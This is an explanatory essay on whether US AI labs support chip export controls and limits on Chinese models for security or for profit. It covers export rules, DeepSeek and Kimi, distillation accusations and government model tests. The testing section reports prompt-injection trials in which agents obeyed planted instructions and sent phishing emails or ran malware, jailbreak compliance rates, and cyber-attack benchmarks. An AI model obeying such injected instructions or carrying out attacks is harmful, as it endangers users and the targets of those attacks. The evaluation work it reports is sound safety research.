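# Do AI labs back export controls and Chinese model bans for security or for competitive advantage?

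## Chip controls, Chinese models and what Washington has done

Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, have urged the US government to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. OpenAI has also asked for limits on AI models made in China. The two companies and their allies in Washington present these requests as national security policy. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, regards the requests as protectionism, as do many open-source advocates, some Trump administration officials and Chinese commentators.

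The dispute is hard to settle because a rule that weakens a Chinese AI company can make the United States safer and an American lab richer at the same time. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. Ten days later, The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, might have to push its next flagship model into 2027, partly because of the rule. An official worried about Chinese hacking tools and an American lab selling a competing model would both see that delay as time gained, so the delay is not evidence of why anyone wanted the rule.

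### Chips, weights and distillation

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models and run them for customers. It comes from specialised chips, and the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them at once. A company that can't buy enough chips must train smaller models, train more slowly, or rent chips in someone else's data centre.

Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. In this dispute the goods are mainly AI chips and the machines that make them, but the rules can also cover models. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the government briefly put export controls on Anthropic in 2026, leading the company to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

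A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private and sells access to the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Any company with servers can offer the same open-weight model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it and creates a problem for firms whose income depends on charging more.

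Because the weights are open, a US company can run a Chinese model on American servers without sending any data to China. The China specialist Samm Sacks argued in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that what matters is who owns and operates the server. Hosting the model in the US addresses concerns about data, but not concerns that the model may carry hidden flaws from its training or that its developer can't recall it once hackers have a copy.

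Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs routinely distill their own models to make small, cheap versions of big, expensive ones. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) called the technique legitimate and useful in general, but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models. China rejects the charge.

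How much distillation has helped is less clear. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth and Chow, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, and Anthropic stands to gain if officials believe it.

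### Four measures that people confuse

"Restricting Chinese AI" covers at least four policies that hurt different people, though people on both sides talk about it as one policy.

Limits on chip sales to China reduce what Chinese developers can build. Nvidia is the American company that loses customers as a result. The AI labs lose nothing directly, since they buy chips rather than sell them.

Governments can act against distillation by sanctioning the companies that do it, and labs can set up their own defences. Anthropic introduced such defences in October 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, relayed the company's statement that the defences had cut the volume of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, but had also lost it some revenue and caused some disruption to honest users.

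Bans on using Chinese models restrict American customers. A ban that covers only government systems protects official data and takes little business from a Chinese developer that gives its weights away, but a ban that covered every US company would remove the cheapest competition from the labs' home market. Most of the suspicion about the labs' motives concerns a general ban, and much of the confusion comes from treating a request for any other measure as a request for a general ban.

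In a July 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests that would apply to American and Chinese models alike. He also denied ever having sought a ban on open-weight models. A strict test would probably still be harder on open developers, who have to get a model right before they publish its weights, than on closed labs, which can fix a model after release.

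### The chip rules since 2022

The Biden administration issued the first of the current rules on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to sell China any chip that reached two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, reached both. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which were much the same but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and sold them to China legally.

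Commerce closed that gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection test and judged chips on total processing performance and on performance relative to the chip's area, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's processing speed but more and faster memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory, so the H20 was poor for training but decent for serving customers.

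In January 2025, a week before leaving office, Biden's officials published the "diffusion rule", which extended the controls from China to most of the world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced caps on how much compute they could import.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed shut out.

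The middle tier was meant partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it tighter. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Trump's officials also reversed themselves on the H20. In April 2025 they told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July they promised to grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales, and Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

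In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and Commerce wrote the policy into its rules in January 2026. The H200 matches the H100 in processing speed, which makes it more than six times as fast as the H20. The administration put a 25% duty on the chips, and Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked shipments anyway, according to Thubron's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China...*. The government had barred a chip as a security risk and later charged for permission to sell a faster one, so its policy is not clearly about security alone either.

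By 2026 the largest remaining gap in the controls was that a Chinese developer could rent Nvidia chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia and train on them without importing any. On 16 November 2026 Commerce announced a rule against this, in a form that let it skip the usual public comment period. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the main terms. Data centres and chip exporters must check whether companies from embargoed countries own or control their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences, because Commerce sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. All five countries were in the diffusion rule's middle tier, so the administration has in effect restored part of the policy it scrapped.

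The rule took effect on 19 November. Moonshot AI, one of Z.AI's Chinese rivals, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas compute altogether, The Business Times reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He praised it for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and for protecting "America's lead in the AI race", and the second of those phrases would suit a general or a shareholder. Smuggling is a separate hole in the controls, and one on which senators questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia on 3 December. (Huang had resigned as chief executive in November, days before the rule came out, and returned to the post on 23 November.)

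### Chinese models in the United States

Few people in Washington thought much about Chinese models until January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab owned by a hedge fund, released R1. The open-weight model came close to the best that OpenAI sold at the time. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record one-day loss for any US company. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that specialists had followed the lab's early work, but that it was overlooked in the broader American debate.

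DeepSeek had trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule and that the 2023 rule then barred. The episode is consistent with both the conclusion of export control supporters, that the loophole had done serious damage, and that of opponents, that controls push Chinese engineers to get more out of limited hardware.

Governments first restricted DeepSeek on their own devices. Texas barred it from state devices within days, and New York and Virginia followed in February 2025. That month, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers. More than a year later, on 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove any they had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. It disclosed the order only in October.

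The reasons it gave concern data and software security: DeepSeek's own service collects personal information, its servers are in China, and the models might contain malware. *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the order does not cite the security agencies' distillation advisory, but that advisory came out six weeks later. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not stop private companies and individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, 2026, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*).

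The argument about private companies intensified that same July. Moonshot announced a model called Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, wrote that independent measures placed it within one generation of American frontier models. It cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*. Talk of restrictions had begun before the announcement. On 8 July, Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, reported that the government was unhappy with American companies' use of Chinese models.

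Officials had in fact been turning over ideas since 2025. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, summarised reporting by Axios on what they considered:

- putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive US goods and technology only under licence
- public warnings from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office
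- an executive order that would make US companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models

Colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked all of these, but several of those colleagues had left by July 2026. Axios's sources also said that major AI companies or their allies brought the administration proposals to restrict open-source models every few months. This would be damaging if true, but the sources were anonymous and the account doesn't identify any company. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters that he had taken part in no conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*), but his denial covers only himself.

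The Entity List came up most often as a threat, but it would do less than people tend to assume. It restricts what others may send to a listed company, but does not by itself stop an American from downloading that company's weights. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and its models remain free to download. Listing would hurt a developer mainly by limiting its supply of chips and other American technology, which makes it closer to a chip control than to a ban on use. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that officials then shelved the decision to avoid friction with Beijing.

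After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accepted ordinary distillation but called covert, industrial-scale distillation theft. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had done the latter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and Beijing promised to retaliate. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* also lists a proposed emergency declaration that would restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models.

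In mid-October Zhou found no general ban on Chinese models and no Entity listing over distillation, and that has not changed since. Private US companies can still download Kimi K3, DeepSeek's models or Alibaba's Qwen, modify them and build products on them, and many do. Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service, and the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi. In October 2026 the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks usage, were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026).

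Two bills would tighten the rules for government. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would place similar limits on the Defense Department. It names ten developers and also covers "derivative models" substantially made from a restricted one. A software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private buyers might then drop Chinese models for all customers to avoid maintaining two versions of its product.

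The administration's latest idea for private companies is to make them disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the plan, three people told Reuters in November. The aim was to discourage companies from using the models by embarrassing them, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the plan was advancing.

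Two days later, on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and Moolenaar's select committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees conceded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance. In their foreword, the chairmen raised both commercial and security concerns, citing Chinese prices that American developers "struggle to match" and models that help hackers. Their most alarming example was Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which they said could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That comparison came from "an American frontier AI developer", a competitor of Zhipu. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not sell models, separately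 rated Zhipu's as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released.

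## The case that the labs are acting for security

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei asked in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* whether a cheap, good Chinese model had weakened the case for keeping chips from China. He argued that R1's success made chip controls more important, and he declined to discuss whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his own.

### Amodei's argument about chips

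Amodei's reasoning starts from scaling laws. Developers get better models by putting more compute into training, and the improvement is fairly predictable. As an illustration, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep finding cheaper ways to get the same result, and he guessed that the cost of reaching a given level was falling about fourfold a year. Companies put the savings into training better models, so their total spending stays the same or rises.

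He then applied this to DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek put the training run at about $6 million. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months earlier. A year of ordinary progress would make an equally good model about four times cheaper, and Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the American models by a further factor of two. A cost eight times lower would therefore be "on trend". What was new, he thought, was that a Chinese company had got there first. (This was also a reassuring conclusion for anyone who had invested in Anthropic.)

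The $6 million covered only one training run. Amodei cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American labs had only two to three times as many. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, made a similar argument in testimony to the House science committee. He saw "some merit" in parts of the claim that export controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had made huge numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

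The last step in the argument is Amodei's forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. If China got the chips anyway, he expected a "bipolar world" in which both the United States and China had such systems and China could put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it didn't, he expected a "unipolar world", at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies had them. They might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems.

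Amodei added that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary. He said its staff seemed to be "smart, curious researchers" but were "beholden to an authoritarian government". He said he wanted to keep that government from gaining military dominance but did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

### Anthropic's position in 2026

By May 2026 Anthropic had added distillation to its argument, as a second way around the chip controls. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington stops smuggling, blocks Chinese access to overseas data centres and punishes distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its military and economy.

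To show why a lead over China matters, Anthropic pointed to its own Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. It argued that if a Chinese lab had built the model first, the Communist Party would have been the first to be able to use it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also cited an analysis estimating that Huawei's chip output, measured by total processing performance, would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those figures are right, China can't easily replace the chips that export controls deny it.

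The same paper calls for the government to promote exports of American AI. In the good future it describes, Chinese AI firms win almost no customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". Anthropic's reason is that countries running on Chinese data centres would be exposed to pressure from Beijing, which is a real security concern. But that future would also bring American labs very large sales, so this part of the paper is weak evidence about motive.

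Amodei's July 2026 post, published by Anthropic during the argument over Kimi K3, is more useful because it considers the measures separately. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. The worst such model might be one that a lab trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and the state security ministry, so this threat hardly depends on whether Chinese labs publish weights or American businesses use them. His second fear was that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He argued that open weights increase this second danger because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but that a ban on use would not stop the attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate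 American businesses.

He supported three measures: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He wrote that a ban on use "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He had already raised his second fear soon after R1 came out, when he discussed DeepSeek's willingness to produce information about bioweapons in an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

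Anthropic rejects the measure that would help it most, which is some evidence that it is sincere. But that evidence is limited, because the other measures would also help the company. Curbing distillation would make it harder for rivals to copy what Anthropic sells, and chip controls slow those rivals down.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

OpenAI's request was broader and more openly commercial. Its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), sent the White House science office 15 pages of proposals on 13 March 2025. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and argued that Chinese law requires it to comply with demands for user data. He also argued that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm. This would make them risky in critical infrastructure, as Huawei's equipment had been.

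Many headlines reported that OpenAI wanted a ban on Chinese models. The text is narrower. Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers of Biden's diffusion rule and letting many more countries into the top one. He then listed security requirements that top-tier countries "could" apply to protect American technology in their data centres:

- no relationships with the military or intelligence services of China and other bottom-tier countries
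- a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and on models that "violate user privacy and create security risks"
- corporate control by companies with headquarters in top-tier countries
- strong cybersecurity, including protection of model weights

The second item would not have stopped a programmer from running a Chinese model on a laptop. Its wording is also unclear about whether it covers every Chinese model or only those that fail the privacy and security test. But most commercial AI runs in data centres, and Lehane wanted a top tier that included most of the democratic world. Such a rule could have shut Chinese models out of a lot of business.

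Elsewhere he proposed "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips". He listed this among ways to "expand market share" in top-tier countries, not among the security requirements. He also asked the government to remove the caps on how much compute individual countries could import, which would have loosened the controls for most of the world.

The remaining requests were about OpenAI's business at home. Lehane wanted federal protection from state AI laws, of which legislators had proposed 781 that year. He argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He also wanted the government to defend the view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, and warned that otherwise "the race for AI is effectively over". Lehane cited China as a reason for almost everything OpenAI wanted, so the warnings about DeepSeek,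 even if true, are poor evidence that security motivated the submission.

### State control and data

Lehane offered no evidence that the Chinese state owned or ran DeepSeek. The lab grew out of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund, and Allen traced some of its engineering methods to High-Flyer's work on machine learning. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. Other technology executives attended too, and an invitation from Xi doesn't prove that the state controls the company.

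There is better support for a weaker claim, that Beijing can make a private lab do what it wants. In July, The Wire China (2026) recounted a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models. The strictest option was to bar public release. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China also found that leading Chinese developers were covering heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. "State-subsidized" therefore looks like a fair description of the sector. But in early 2025 OpenAI had not shown that DeepSeek was "state-controlled", and Amodei's "beholden" was more accurate.

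The argument from Chinese data law is sound for DeepSeek's app, which sends whatever users type to the company's servers. It doesn't apply when a company runs open weights on its own machines, because the developer then receives no data. People often extend the argument to open weights anyway. For example, ThreatBeat's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* points out that the National Intelligence Law requires Chinese developers to assist intelligence work even if their models are free to download, then warns that users' code and business plans end up in systems that China's security services can reach.

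Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. The two House committees accepted that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

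Lehane's point about manipulation survives the move to American servers, since a flaw that Beijing had ordered would travel with the weights.

### The distillation accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic published their main accusations within two weeks of each other in February 2026. OpenAI told the House select committee in a memo that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and had used "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also tied some of the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

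Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. The exchanges concentrated on coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

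Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses, request metadata and signs in their infrastructure, and in some cases from what industry partners had seen on their own platforms. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't inspect those records, but Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told the House select committee in April 2026 that Google and xAI had made similar complaints. The White House also issued a memo in support that month. According to ASIS International, Kratsios objected in the memo that distillers can strip out safety protections and undercut the American market.

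Anthropic argued that the accusations strengthen the case for export controls, because distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' progress and large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. That may well be true. But the argument can attribute a Chinese lab's falling behind to the controls and its catching up to theft, so neither outcome tests it. Testing it would require measuring how much distillation improved a particular model, which a count of exchanges does not do.

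### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several Chinese models. It has orders to support American leadership in AI, so it isn't wholly neutral.

*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the first large study by NIST's CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. In simulations, testers planted malicious instructions in material given to AI agents. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than those built on American frontier models, and some sent phishing emails or ran malware. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests,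 compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI did not report a planted backdoor.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) focused mainly on how far China lagged, and it put V4 about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had implied a lag of about two months. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

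CAISI's estimate is the more believable of the two because CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included private ones that developers couldn't train for. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI also reported a result unfavorable to American labs, that V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. An eight-month gap falls between the two outcomes Amodei described in 2025, one in which China's labs are level with American ones and one in which they are shut out.

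In July 2026, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber abilities level with those of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, so the poor results of 2025 don't apply to all of them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the same month, describes British and American tests of Kimi K3. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models, though it finished the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks.

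These results support some policies better than others. Weak resistance to hijacking is a good reason for a bank or government agency to avoid a model. But the hacking results point to a danger for anyone criminals might attack, including people who have never used Chinese AI, and a ban on use by American companies would not protect them. The problem is also not limited to Chinese models, because anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes, and that applies to American ones too.

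### Where the China hawks go further

Politicians and analysts with no model to sell have made a similar case to the labs', often in stronger terms. In an April 2025 report, the House select committee called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop. The committee also thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models, and said the company reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. It recommended wider and better-enforced export controls, action on the risks from Chinese models, and preparation for "strategic surprise", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage*.

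The hawks disagree with Amodei about American businesses using Chinese models. He considers that use irrelevant to his main fear. The chairmen of the two House committees regard it as a threat in itself and compare it to Huawei's spread through rural phone networks, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to undo. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one embedded Chinese model could take six months gives the comparison some support, but it is imperfect because the owner of a downloaded model doesn't depend on the developer to keep it running.

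Think tanks have also gone further than the labs on Chinese developers. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and a Party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". An August commentary by the same analyst (CNAS 2026) opposes a ban on Chinese models but calls for "direct action to degrade China's AI developers", so even someone who wants to damage those developers may see little use in banning their models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the point was not to target DeepSeek in particular, but by 2026 Anthropic had moved closer to the think tanks' position and was naming individual labs and asking for penalties.

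### Whether a lead makes AI safer

People who worry mainly about humans losing control of AI disagree about these policies, and few of them care which company sells the most. One side thinks a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. Anthropic took the same view in its May 2026 paper, arguing that in a close race companies would skip prudent tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It added that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

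In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to an earlier version of Amodei's strategy. He called the contest a "suicide race" because, he argued, neither country knows how to control the systems it is racing to build, and both lose if either one builds them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because they expected rivals to answer an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with sabotage. They still wanted governments to track AI chips, so one can support some chip controls while rejecting the pursuit of a decisive lead.

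Much depends on how the leading country would use its extra time. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if that country is willing to slow down. Amodei's 2025 essay describes a lead that AI systems help to extend, and the American lead is still growing in the good future described in Anthropic's 2026 paper. Anthropic wrote in that paper of "breathing room" to set rules, but did not say how much of the 12 to 24 months American labs should give up for safety. If they gave up none, they would reach the dangerous systems just as soon as before. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* makes a simpler complaint, that American and Chinese dominance are not the only choices.

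It is also uncertain whether chip controls could produce a unipolar world. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of Amodei's essay on an AI safety forum, one objection was that China and several others could steal the first such models almost immediately. A more charitable reading there was that thieves probably wouldn't have enough compute to compete. In that case, the controls would still limit what China could do with a stolen model, but the American lead would depend as much on the labs' own security as on the chip controls.

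## The case that the labs are protecting their business

Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales but don't directly cost Anthropic or OpenAI anything, so it's unsurprising that Nvidia has repeatedly accused Anthropic of passing off a commercial interest as national security.

### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

On 30 April 2025, two weeks before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, Anthropic called for tighter controls and a crackdown on smuggling in a post. It claimed that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them "alongside live lobsters". *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quoted an Nvidia spokesperson who scoffed at the idea that anyone moved "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" that way and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic answered that national security was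 "bigger than the interest of any single company".

Nvidia had some basis for disputing the claim that AI chips are smuggled in fake baby bumps. Chinese customs officers caught a woman in 2022 with about 200 processors under a fake belly, but the processors were ordinary Intel computer chips. People who smuggle AI chips in bulk rely more on false paperwork. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

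A larger case may involve Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American officials are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never publicly acknowledged such smuggling before, and Nvidia had long denied it.

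Huang also said he had learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, so he already knew about it when Nvidia mocked Anthropic's "tall tales". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month later, in June 2025. Huang testified that Nvidia's inspectors had got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied lying and said he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

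Anthropic was right that smuggling was a serious problem, but it could still have wanted a crackdown because one would hurt its competitors.

Anthropic and Nvidia argued again that summer, over open models. In an interview on 30 July 2025, the interviewer said Huang and others had claimed that Amodei thought only he could build AI safely and wanted to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Nvidia responded that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic (both statements reported in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Regulatory capture means that a company or industry shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public.

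Anthropic restated its support for export controls. It had said earlier that Amodei wanted a national transparency standard for AI developers, including Anthropic. Amodei called open source a "red herring" because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. That is a fair technical point, but it doesn't answer Nvidia's commercial one, because published weights are cheap to use whatever they are called.

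Huang was vaguer in July 2026, when he said some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage" but didn't name any. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* notes that Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which may explain why he didn't name companies.

Nvidia's own interest is at least as plain as the labs'. It wants to sell chips to China, and it gains when anyone, including a Chinese lab, publishes a good free model, because cheap models spread and people need chips to run them. It also has unusual influence over the rules. Axios (2025) reported that the administration dropped its restrictions on some Nvidia chips in July 2025 after meeting Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that when Huang briefly lost his job in November 2026, Trump called him twice and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board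 about his return. If regulatory capture means getting rules changed in one's own favour, Nvidia has had more success with this administration than Anthropic has.

In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, directs the accusation at Huang instead. She says he spent years "boosting the profits of his company" by putting national security at risk.

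### Whether chip controls backfire

Nvidia argues that chip controls help China in the end, which is a more serious argument than the one about motives. Huang told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025 that "our absence will not stop demand" and that Huawei was already stepping in.

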